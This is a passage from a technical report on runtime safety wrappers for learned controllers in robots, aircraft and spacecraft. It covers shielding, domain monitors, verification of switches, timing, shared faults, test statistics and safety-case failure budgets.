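In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield this way for programs that learn only from recorded data. They assume that engineers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is. They prove that, with a chosen confidence, every action the shield permits has a true risk within the threshold, provided every state has at least one action that meets it. As with the other limits on single actions, the risk is calculated assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, so the total risk can still build up.

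The implementation weakens the proof slightly because it centres its intervals on a smoothed estimate, while Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed proportion. With the smoothing used in two of the tests, 2 slips in 100 two-outcome trials would give an estimate of 5.6% instead of 2%. The difference shrinks with more data.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated tasks, the largest with about 118,000 states. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a simplified Pac-Man game, even the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than all the unshielded runs combined. In a task set on a frozen lake with holes, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With enough data, shielded and unshielded learners performed about equally well.

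The policy that collected the dataset acted at random half the time in three of these tasks and 95% of the time in the fourth, which involves keeping a boat from going over a waterfall. Such random behavior is harmless in a simulation but unacceptable on most physical machines.

### Gathering data before there is a shield

Building the shield requires data about risky moves, which the robot can't safely try without a shield. Engineers can gather the data where accidents do little harm, as with the padded wall, or have a person drive. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes the sampled transitions are already available, so it guarantees safety with high confidence throughout learning and use, but not during the sampling itself.

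In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead accept some accidents. Their learner starts with no data, and the program recomputes the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes. They again assume the possible transitions are known. At first, every action looks too dangerous, so the shield permits only those that look least risky.

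A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement because it blocks untried actions as well as those known to be dangerous, and the learner then never collects the data that would show that an untried action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner pick a random action on 5% of steps, even if the shield forbids it. They also tested an optimistic shield, which uses the favourable end of each interval. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the cautious shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it.

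Neither approach guarantees safety while the system learns. The default method for updating the intervals also has no statistical guarantee. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality has one, but it sometimes needed more data than the learner collected.

The experiments used five simulated tasks with 202 to 2,000 states, a 5% threshold and 100 repetitions. In a task that rewards the learner for approaching a gravity well, the final unshielded policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes and the adaptively shielded policy in about 4%. The adaptively shielded policy crashed about as often as a policy whose shield used the true probabilities, but earned less than half the reward.

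In an aircraft task, however, the final policy had an 8.3% risk, above the threshold. The learner had found an imperfect route early, and frequent visits narrowed the intervals along it. This made the route look safer than unexplored alternatives, so the shield kept the learner there. Looking too few steps ahead also caused failures. In a task with a choice between two 100-step roads, shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let the learner take a road with a 40% risk, while those that looked at least 100 steps ahead made it take the safe road.

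A more careful approach starts with a small set of states that engineers already trust. For the robot and the wall, they might assume braking of only 0.25 m/s² and require d ≥ 2v². As measurements show that the brakes are stronger, the set can grow towards d ≥ v²/2. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* applies this approach to systems with random motion. It assumes an initial safe set, a finite list of actions, and known features that describe how transition probabilities depend on the state and action. If the features describe the system correctly, engineers can use data from visited states to draw conclusions about unvisited ones.

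The program tests each proposed enlargement on fresh data, collected in separate runs under a fixed policy. It accepts the enlarged set only if a cautious estimate confirms every state in it. With the chosen confidence, some policy can then keep the system inside the accepted set for a stated number of steps, with high probability, from any state in the set. The chance of error grows with the number of enlargements, so ten tests at 95% confidence could have as much as a 40% chance of accepting at least one bad set.

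The experiment used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Two learning algorithms each had 30 training runs of 4,000 steps.

| Learning algorithm | Runs without a violation: no shield → shield | Runs that reached the goal: no shield → shield |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, a neural network | 9 → 30 | 23 → 28 |
| SARSA, a linear method | 9 → 30 | 23 → 20 |

The shield prevented every violation, but it made the second algorithm less likely to build up enough speed. The researchers tuned how conservative the estimate was by hand instead of deriving it from a confidence level, so the results show that the method can work but do not test whether it achieves the stated confidence.

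### Comparing predicted and observed motion

All these methods treat the environment as fixed. Thousands of trials on a dry floor give a narrow interval that is wrong once the floor is wet. The wrapper can detect such a change by predicting the next state and comparing it with the measurement. After half a second of full braking from 4 m/s, the robot should be moving at 3.5 m/s. If it is moving at 3.75 m/s, it is braking at only 0.5 m/s². If each speed reading is accurate to 0.05 m/s, measurement error cannot explain the difference.

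A Kalman filter can make this comparison continuously by predicting each measurement and weighing the discrepancy against the expected noise. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu list the filter among the tools for checking a signal against a motion model, but they did not use it in their study.

Comparing the model's predictions with the robot's actual motion tests only the parts of the model that the robot is using. A coasting robot moves the same way on wet and dry floors, so its braking could be weaker than the model predicts for several minutes without causing a mismatch. Engineers can test the braking by having the robot brake briefly while it still has plenty of room.

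Errors in probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance of slipping, but the true chance has risen to 30%. A monitor that raises an alarm after six or more slips in 20 moves would miss this change in 42% of 20-move batches. If the true chance were still 10%, it would give a false alarm in about 1% of batches. The robot could also reach the wall long before making 20 moves.

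### Checking the operating conditions

Some assumptions can be checked before they affect the motion. A *domain monitor* compares present conditions with the operational design domain, and another check can compare each input with the training data. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) flight-tested both checks on a drone that stood in for an air taxi, with a neural network searching camera images for people on the landing site. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*.

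The team set the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. The limits required the drone to stay inside marked areas of an airfield, fly 20 to 50 m above the ground at no more than 10 m/s, and keep its camera within 10° of vertical. The team made 12 flights, all but the first over mannequins, and deliberately broke several of the limits. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them by hand.

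| | All flights | Images within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins that the network found | 51% | 87% |

The limits clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. Even within them, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so a domain monitor cannot replace a check on the network's output. Because the lower limit is 20 m, the network can support the decision to land but not the last part of the descent, when someone might still walk onto the site.

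The monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (as a measure of contrast) to detect unfamiliar images. On one flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge score never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the flights within the domain. A monitor without the edge score would have missed this fault, and other faults may leave all four measures unchanged.

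The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested whether it could recognise bad conditions, not whether the aircraft would respond safely. In follow-on work, Torens and Gupta's *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* presents a framework that simulates daylight, rain, snow and fog, monitors the domain during these simulations and uses the results to refine the domain's limits.

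### Turning analysis into runtime rules

NASA researchers He and Schumann derive such limits by testing the whole system in a simulator. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* studies an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. Their program SYSAI runs the simulator, fits a statistical model to the results and chooses the next test where the result is likely to be most informative, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs. The choice of tests matters because each run takes about three minutes.

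A second program, R2U2, checks the resulting rules on board. The table shows how findings about two different networks became rules.

| Finding in simulation | Rule during operation |
|---|---|
| Only some starting positions and headings keep the aircraft within 40 feet of the line | Start only in that region |
| Success drops after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow falls across the view | Operate only from 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. |
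| Network 2 is more accurate on one side of the line | Use network 2 there |
| Dirt on certain parts of the lens misleads network 1 much more than network 2 | Switch to network 2 when dirt covers those parts |

The dirt rule avoids needless alarms. A dirt patch made little difference in most positions, but one near the horizon or the front wheel could make the system fail. He and colleagues use a conventional algorithm to find dark patches, compare their positions with a map of the sensitive areas, and check that the obstruction persists.

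Other rules use temporal logic to ignore brief disturbances. For example, an aircraft near the right edge of the runway must not keep pointing further right for more than ten seconds. R2U2 also checks that the network's output neither freezes nor jumps, and limits how often the system may switch components. If neither network meets the rules, a fallback takes over. R2U2 can also use Bayesian networks to calculate the probability of a fault from uncertain evidence. He and colleagues had not yet used this feature, and the rules that He and Schumann list use logic and signal processing.

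The rules are only as general as the simulations behind them. The time limit is a proxy for the direction of the light, so it may be wrong in another season or on another runway. It also allows half an hour of operation after success begins to drop. He and Schumann treat the monitor's approval as assurance that the selected network is safe at that moment. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the analyses they show vary the time of day and the dirt separately, and the two may interact.

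### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if the system has a suitable response. The table shows four options for the robot if it is moving at 4 m/s when it detects that its brakes provide only 0.5 m/s² of deceleration.

| Response | What it relies on | Effect for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the margin | A sound limit on the new error | It must start braking 16 m from the wall instead of 8 m |
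| Restrict speed | Enough room to slow down | At 2 m/s, it needs only 4 m to stop |
| Hand over | A person or controller unaffected by the fault, and time | A person who takes five seconds to react uses up 20 m |
| Stop | Enough braking distance, and a safe place to stop | It needs 16 m |

The choice depends on what has failed. Switching to another neural network does not help if the brakes are weak. If the camera is unreliable, engineers may have no basis for choosing a wider margin, because they no longer know how large the error can be.

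An air taxi cannot simply stop when it may have detected a person on the landing site. Torens and colleagues suggest that it could land elsewhere, ask a pilot for help, or hover and check again. These options can run out, and an attacker could exhaust them by causing repeated false detections. Torens and colleagues also suggest setting warning levels inside the domain's limits to give the pilot time to react. If the aircraft descends at 2 m/s and the pilot needs five seconds, the warning about the 20 m limit has to come at 30 m.

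Sometimes the alarm comes too late for any response to help. In the wet-floor example from the start of the report, the robot first brakes 8 m from the wall, and the monitor correctly detects the weak brakes half a second later. By then the robot is already braking as hard as it can, but it is 6.1 m from the wall, moving at 3.75 m/s, and needs 14.1 m to stop.

To prevent the collision, the monitor must raise the alarm while the fallback would still work with the weaker brakes. If the robot starts a half-second brake test 20 m from the wall, it ends the test 18.1 m away and needs 14.1 m to stop, which leaves 4 m for computing and reacting.

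Engineers can make this test a condition for the faster driving mode. The wrapper would assume 0.5 m/s² until a recent test had shown 1 m/s², and return to 0.5 m/s² when the result became too old or the floor changed. But a test 20 m from the wall cannot detect a puddle right in front of it. If puddles can form there, the wrapper must always use the wet-floor figure, or somebody has to keep the floor dry.

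## Checking the wrapper and testing the complete system

Once a robot relies on a wrapper, a wrong braking figure or a late command from it can cause a collision that nothing else will prevent. Engineers therefore check the wrapper first, using proofs where they can, and then test it together with the learned controller, the sensors and the machine.

### What to prove about a switch

A proof that a switch is safe has to show that it acts in time, that the fallback takes over only in states from which it can recover, and that returning control to the learned component is safe and does not cause rapid switching back and forth.

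At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general theorem about such switches with PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. They treat the learned controller as a black box. Their monitor does not watch continuously but checks its condition at least once every τ seconds. To use the theorem, a designer has to prove four statements about the particular machine:

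1. At the start, the machine is safe and meets either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition.
2. Whatever the learned controller does between two checks, the machine stays safe. If the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition holds.
3. From every state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.
4. When the fallback gives up control, the monitor's condition holds again.

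In one example, a drone follows another and has to stay more than D metres behind it. Both fly at speeds between Vmin and Vmax, and the fallback slows the follower to Vmin at a rate A. While working on the proof, the researchers found they had to assume that the time between checks, τ, is at most (Vmax − Vmin)/A. For speeds from 0 to 4 m/s and braking at 1 m/s², the limit is four seconds.

The switching condition printed in the paper appears to be wrong. It lets the learned controller fly while the gap exceeds D + (Vmax − Vmin)t − At²/2, where t = τ + (Vmax − Vmin)/A. Suppose the leader hovers, so that it acts like the wall, D is zero and τ is 0.2 seconds. The formula then gives a minimum gap of 7.98 m, but the follower needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, plus 0.8 m for the distance it may cover before the next check. The formula's minimum gap also shrinks as τ grows, and reaches zero when τ is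 four seconds. The mistake may be only in the paper, because the proof is in separate files. Engineers should still compare the formula in the proof with the one in the program, and try both on a case they can work out by hand.

The paper's second example handles the delay correctly. Two drones approach head-on, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. The required gap is D + 2Vmax(τ + √(2D/A)), where τ is the time between checks and the square root is the time the drone needs to move D metres sideways from rest. With D = 50 m, A = 1 m/s² and a top speed Vmax of 10 m/s, the gap is 250 m with continuous monitoring and 270 m with one check per second.

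In the third example, the wrapper keeps a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular area. The learned controller flies the aircraft in an inner circle, and the fallback turns it back towards the centre when it enters the surrounding ring. The ring must be as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the largest turning radius. For an aircraft that flies at up to 20 m/s along each axis, turns at 0.2 radians per second and checks its position every half-second, the width is 14 m plus 283 m, or 297 m. The inner circle also needs a radius of more than 400 m, because otherwise the aircraft could circle the centre without ever pointing at it.

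In this example, the learned controller may regain control as soon as the aircraft re-enters the inner circle. It can then head straight out again, so the safety proof does not rule out endless switching between controllers. Limiting the switching requires a separate argument, like the one showing that the rover could not trigger another switch for at least four steps.

For a filter, engineers have to prove that there is always a command that satisfies all the constraints at once, as the example of the robot with the boxes showed. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) lists the evidence needed to trust a filter, including reviewed models of the machine and its disturbances, known control rates and delays, corner cases, and checks on the simulator itself. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi,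 Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that can establish before deployment that such a command exists throughout a region.

### Allowing for delay

Suppose the robot is moving at 4 m/s and its brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the measurement that should trigger them. If the motor is still accelerating at 1 m/s² during that time, the robot covers 0.82 m and reaches 4.2 m/s. It then needs 8.82 m to stop, so the total is 9.64 m, compared with 8 m without the delay. At an initial speed of v m/s, with the same acceleration and braking rates, a delay of T seconds adds 2vT + T² metres.

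T has to include the time spent reading the sensor, computing, sending the command, waiting for the next control cycle and waiting for the brakes to respond. The hazard analysis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a wrapper designed for requested actions that arrive within set rate and delay limits. Engineers have to test those limits, and the wrapper needs a rule for requests that arrive late or not at all.

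An ordinary shield counts time in steps, so it can't represent a deadline that falls between them. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) compute shields from timed automata, finite-state models with clocks. In their example, a light must stay on for between one and five time units after someone switches it on. The shield can replace an output that would turn the light off too early. But if the system does nothing, there is no output to replace, so the shield takes a "last-chance action" at the last moment when a violation can still be avoided.

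The robot coasting at 4 m/s, 10 m from the wall, uses up its 2 m margin in half a second. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the shield must send the braking command within 0.3 seconds, even if the learned controller might have braked moments later. The same paper also constructs shields that return control within a guaranteed time after a fault.

Average computing time is a poor guide to whether a wrapper will meet its deadline. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) reports 10,000 timings of a filter on a radiation-tolerant processor. The mean was 0.124 milliseconds, and the slowest run took 0.404 milliseconds. The neural network took about 0.026 milliseconds on average, but one run that included just-in-time compilation took 0.79 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid that delay by running the program once before the machine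 moves. All these times are short for the robot, which travels 1.6 mm in 0.404 milliseconds at 4 m/s. However, the slowest of 10,000 runs is not a proven maximum, and other programs on the same processor could slow the filter.

A proven maximum running time requires an algorithm with a limited number of steps. Optimisation software usually repeats its calculation until the answer is accurate enough. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) write in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that such stopping rules do not directly limit the number of steps or show whether the calculation failed or the problem has no solution. For a filter with one safety constraint and separate limits on each of n commands, their method finds the exact answer in at most 2n steps.

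Another option is to stop searching for a safe command after a fixed number of steps and use the fallback if none has been found, as the filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) report a worst-case time of 28.04 microseconds for a filter on an electric motor drive, well within the 150 microseconds available. They also offer a faster learned approximation, but their safety guarantee covers only the exact filter.

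### Faults that disable both controller and wrapper

Suppose the learned controller and the wrapper each fail on one run in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one run in a million. But if both use the same distance sensor, and it freezes at a high reading on one run in 10,000, they fail together about 100 times as often.

| Shared part | Possible fault | Protection | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
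| Sensor | The reading freezes at 20 m | A second sensor of a different kind | Freeze the reading during an approach |
| Processor | The network uses so much computing time that the wrapper misses its deadline | A separate processor, and brakes that engage when the wrapper's signal stops | Overload the processor |
| Power | A voltage drop restarts both programs | Brakes that engage without power | Cut the power at full speed |
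| Model | The training simulator and the wrapper both assume braking at 1 m/s² | A braking figure measured on the real floor | Brake on a wet floor |

Simulation can easily miss a wrong braking figure in the wrapper. If the test simulator uses the same figure, no simulated run will reveal the error.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) describes two backups for the wrapper. A latched fallback takes over if the wrapper proves insufficient or develops a fault. A last resort, such as a safe mode that points the spacecraft's solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth, backs up the fallback. These backups help only if the fault that disables the wrapper does not also disable them.

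### What to measure

The most obvious measure is the number of *violations*, such as runs in which the robot hits the wall. Violations should be rare, so engineers also count *near misses*. For the robot, they should define these by the margin d − v²/2 rather than by distance alone. A robot parked 5 cm from the wall is in no danger, but one moving toward it at 4.2 m/s from 9 m away has only 18 cm to spare.

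The *intervention rate* is the share of decisions that the wrapper changes. A rate of 5% could come from one long intervention or fifty brief ones, so it helps to record their number, length and size as well. A very high rate means the test mostly measures the fallback. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the wrapper intervened on 80.6% of steps in one variant of a pendulum controller, and the system behaved essentially like a conventional controller.

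An intervention is *unnecessary* if the run would have stayed safe without it. Engineers can estimate how often interventions are unnecessary by turning the wrapper off and restarting a simulator from the moment of each one. The estimate depends on what the learned controller does next, so retraining the controller can change it.

*Task success* matters because a wrapper can keep a machine safe but prevent it from doing its job. Suppose the robot's goal is directly behind a pillar and its controller always drives straight at the goal. A filter could hold the robot in front of the pillar for ever. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, describe how filters can create such resting points, and endless loops, even when the original controller would have settled at its goal. They remove some of these resting points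 by tuning the controller and the filter together.

An experiment with a neural network for spacecraft inspection shows why one measure is not enough. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), a drone traced the path of a simulated spacecraft, first with the wrapper off and then with it on. The wrapper often intervened to enforce speed limits, and the spacecraft no longer inspected every point. But it used less fuel, because its thrusters had to provide 10 m/s less delta-V (total change in speed).

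### Testing with the wrapper on, off and recording

Engineers can test the complete system with the wrapper on, and test the learned controller alone by turning the wrapper off in a simulator or against a padded wall. If both sets of tests use the same starting states and the same random disturbances, comparing them shows which collisions the wrapper prevented and which runs failed because of it.

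In a third mode, the wrapper records the corrections it would make but does not send them. This is useful when a trusted driver is in control, because it shows how often the wrapper would interrupt good driving. However, the number of recorded corrections can overstate the number of interventions needed. If the driver stays beyond the wrapper's limit for three seconds and the wrapper checks ten times a second, the log will contain 30 corrections, although an active wrapper might have needed only one short intervention. This mode also does not test the brakes or the delay before they respond.

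Tests with the wrapper on can hide a policy that is getting worse. Suppose a robot's old policy would hit a wall on 1% of runs without a wrapper, and a retrained one on 20%. If the wrapper fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the complete system collides once in 100,000 runs with the old policy and once in 5,000 with the new one. A test of 500 runs with the new policy has a 90% chance of showing no collisions. With the wrapper off, the same test would show about 100 collisions. Engineers should therefore repeat the test with the wrapper off after every update, and investigate any rise in how often the wrapper intervenes during operation.

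### Four wrappers on one docking task

Dunlap and colleagues compared two switches and two filters on a simulated spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 km away. One switch and one filter used a formula for the safe set, while the other two simulated a fallback on every cycle. The approaching spacecraft's speed limit was 0.2 m/s plus about 4.1 m/s for every kilometre between the two, and it was not allowed to exceed 10 m/s along any axis. Its main controller ignored these limits, which made the test demanding.

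| Wrapper | Relative computing time | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with a formula | 1.00 | Follows the limit |
| Filter with a formula | 3.25 | Slows earlier and never reaches the limit |
| Switch with simulation | 11.31 | Switches back and forth rapidly |
| Filter with simulation | 13.33 | Looks identical to the other filter |

All four kept the spacecraft within its limits. Dunlap and colleagues recommend a formula where engineers can find one, switches where computing power is scarce, and filters for physical operation if the computer is fast enough.

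The rapid switching may have come from the choice of fallback rather than from the simulation. The first switch's fallback held the spacecraft exactly at its limit, while the other's steered it towards a parking orbit. In the earlier comparison on a car, both switches used the same braking manoeuvre and behaved almost identically.

The simulations also covered only the next five seconds, while one circuit of the parking orbit takes about 102 minutes. That was enough for these speed limits, but not for checking whether the spacecraft would reach the parking orbit. The behaviour shown comes from a single starting state, so the comparison provides little evidence of how often each wrapper would fail.

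### How training with a wrapper changes the policy

When the robot's margin is zero, the wrapper brakes whether the policy requests full acceleration or full braking, so both requests lead to the same motion and the same reward. Training with the wrapper therefore does not teach the policy to brake unless the training program penalises interventions.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies with different wrappers, learning algorithms and penalties. They used ten random seeds for each combination and tested the final policies with the wrapper on and off. The table shows results for one algorithm, PPO, and one wrapper, a switch that simulates its fallback.

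| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with wrapper | Success without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies "sometimes" come to depend on the wrapper and that a penalty makes this less likely. In two-dimensional docking, however, the policies trained with a penalty also succeeded less often with the wrapper on. The researchers take the wide spread of the results as a sign that only some of the ten seeds produced dependent policies. Results for each seed would show whether this is true, but the reported spread in success rates cannot, because any list of passes and failures with the same average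 would have the same spread.

Across all the researchers' experiments, the most reliable method was to train without a wrapper and penalise violations, which is practical only where crashes do no harm. The researchers also tried to reproduce earlier studies that had favoured safe learning methods. Some of those studies had given the new method easier starting states or tuned only that method. Once the researchers corrected for this, almost all the reported improvements disappeared.

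Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found even stronger dependence in a newer experiment, described in *CBF-RL*. They trained policies to steer a simulated agent past obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random environments.

| Used in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
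| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse when run without it than the policy trained with no protection. The safety reward, which penalises requests that the filter would have to correct, accounts for nearly all the improvement in the last column. Adding the filter in training raised the result only from 91.9% to 92.7%, which could easily be chance. With random disturbances added to the motion, the gap widened to 87.6% against 91.7%, so the filter may help more in training when the motion is uncertain.

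Yang and colleagues propose using such policies without a filter on humanoid robots, which have little computing time to spare and noisy estimates of their own state. Their physical robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without one. But in the simulated test, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a strong reason to keep it wherever it can run.

Dependence on the wrapper matters much less if the wrapper stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training and operating with the same filter need not reduce long-run performance. The best policy for the filtered system performs as well as the best policy that is safe without a filter. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set.

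In experiments on two driving tasks, a filter that simulated a fallback prevented every violation during training, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety let some violations through, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Engineers who plan to keep the wrapper can therefore train with it. However, the test results then apply only to that policy and wrapper together, so engineers who change the wrapper have to test the pair again.

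### From simulation to orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of tests that replaces simulated parts with real ones step by step. Its example is a neural network that controls where a small satellite points. The network must keep a sensor aimed at a target and at least 45° away from the Sun.

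| Stage | What is real | Tests before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing | Thousands |
| Processor in the loop | The flight processor | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | The processor, attitude control board and reaction wheels | 8 |
| Robotic emulation | Motion, reproduced by robot arms, drones or air bearings | Skipped, since the task involved no perception |
| Orbit | Everything | Not applicable |

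At every stage, the network's commands change the state it receives next. Traditional processor tests often replay recorded data instead, which can show that a program runs on the hardware but not whether its decisions lead to a dangerous state.

In the processor tests, the team found an error in the calculation of the pointing commands. The network was also sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. The team fixed both problems before the flight. In orbit, the network turned the sensor away from its target when the Sun came too close, as intended.

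The ground tests matched the flight closely, with attitude differences of less than 5° most of the time. The team compared the two after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state, so the match is good evidence that the simulators were accurate, but not that anyone could have predicted the flight in advance.

The team also ran a watchdog program, which monitored activity inside the network, on the flight data. The performance it predicted began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one event on one flight. The team had not yet injected faults into the hardware tests and left the results for the wrapper itself to a later paper, so the published results support the learned controller and the simulators more than the wrapper.

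### What a clean record can prove

FEARL's robot trial had 18 episodes without a collision, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the collision rate. If a system fails with probability p on each run, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% for 18 runs and a failure rate of 15.3%. For larger n, the bound after n runs without a failure is roughly 3/n.

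| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

The last row also applies to the 10,000 timings of the spacecraft filter. Up to 0.03% of runs could take longer than the slowest one observed. At ten decisions per second, that could mean one such run every five or six minutes.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and resemble later use. Suppose the 18 episodes took place in three corridors, six in each, and the corridor alone determines whether the robot crashes. The trial then amounts to three independent tests, and the bound rises to 63%. A change to the software can also invalidate the count. If engineers find and repair a fault after 100 clean runs, those runs tested the old version.

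Many runs also never test the wrapper. If the robot needs it on only 1% of runs, 1,000 runs without a failure include about ten that test it. Those ten successes leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the wrapper fails when needed.

Engineers can test the wrapper faster by starting every run near the edge of the safe set with a controller that always requests full acceleration. If 300 such runs produce no collision, the upper bound on the wrapper's failure rate is about 1%. If the robot needs the wrapper on 1% of ordinary runs, and the test runs are at least as hard as the runs in that 1%, the upper bound for ordinary runs is about one collision in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need about 30,000 collision-free runs to support the same bound.

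## Combining design-time and runtime evidence in a safety argument

Each proof, test or measurement provides evidence about only one part of a system. A proof about the filter does not show that the brakes work, and 300 clean runs near the wall do not show how often the learned controller will need its filter. A *safety argument*, or safety case, uses these results to support one claim about the whole system and lists the assumptions behind each result.

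### An argument for the wall robot

Suppose the robot works in a warehouse with dry floors and solid walls, and drives at up to 4 m/s. A conventional sensor measures its distance from the wall, and a filter corrects any command that would leave the robot unable to stop before the wall. The top claim is that, in these conditions, the robot hits a wall less than once per million hours of driving. Five narrower claims support it.

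| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Full braking slows the robot by at least 1 m/s² | Brake tests on the warehouse floor with the heaviest load | The floor stays dry and the brakes do not wear |
| Distance sensor | It overestimates by at most 0.1 m | Comparison with measured distances | The walls resemble those in the comparison |
| Filter | Every command it sends leaves the robot able to stop | A proof, and tests that start near the limit | Commands reach the motor within the delay used in the proof |
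| Learned controller | It makes at most one unsafe request per 1,000 hours | Tests with the filter off | The tests resemble the real work, and nobody changes the weights |
| Shared faults | Few unsafe requests come from a fault that also disables the filter | Separate sensors and processors, and tests with deliberately broken parts | The list of shared parts is complete |

The last column is the best place to look for weaknesses in this argument. For example, if a cleaner mops the floor, the first assumption fails. The filter's proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this robot, and the top claim loses its support.

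The argument also needs a reason why the five claims together imply the top claim. If the top claim is about how often something happens, that reason is a calculation.

### A failure budget

Suppose the learned controller outputs an unsafe action once per 1,000 hours, and the filter fails to stop one in 10,000 of these actions because the floor is wet, the sensor is wrong or the command arrives late. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the robot hits a wall at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a tenth of the rate the top claim allows.

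Now suppose that 1% of unsafe requests come from a fault that also disables the filter, such as the frozen distance sensor described earlier. If r is the number of unsafe requests per hour, c the share that comes from shared faults and m the chance that a working filter misses a request, then

```
collisions per hour = r × (c + (1 − c) × m)
                    = 10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴)
                    ≈ 10⁻⁵
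```

The robot now hits a wall about once in 100,000 hours, so the top claim is false. The table shows what engineers would gain from three improvements.

| Change | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The filter misses a tenth as many requests | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The controller makes a tenth as many unsafe requests of its own | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shared faults occur a tenth as often | 0.11 × 10⁻⁵ |

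Shared faults cause 99% of the collisions, so a better filter or a better controller makes almost no difference. Even a tenfold reduction in shared faults would just miss the target, which requires cutting them to about 0.09% of unsafe requests.

A shared condition can have the same effect even when no part is broken. Suppose the floor is wet for one hour in 10,000, and the filter misses every unsafe request during that hour. If the controller makes 100 times as many unsafe requests on a wet floor, the collision rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 10⁻⁷. The controller's overall rate of unsafe requests rises by only 1%, so the problem would be hard to see in an average over all its driving.

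The budget also shows which claims engineers can test. Supporting the top claim with 95% confidence through driving alone would take about 3 million collision-free hours, or 340 years for one robot. Testing the parts separately is much faster. About 3,000 hours without an unsafe request would support the controller's figure, and 30,000 runs near the limit without a failure would support the filter's.

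No such shortcut exists for shared faults. To show from experience that they cause less than 0.09% of unsafe requests, engineers would need about 3,300 unsafe requests, none of them due to a shared fault. At one unsafe request per 1,000 hours, that would take 3.3 million hours, longer than it would take to test the top claim directly. Engineers therefore have to support this claim mainly through separate parts and tests that deliberately introduce faults.

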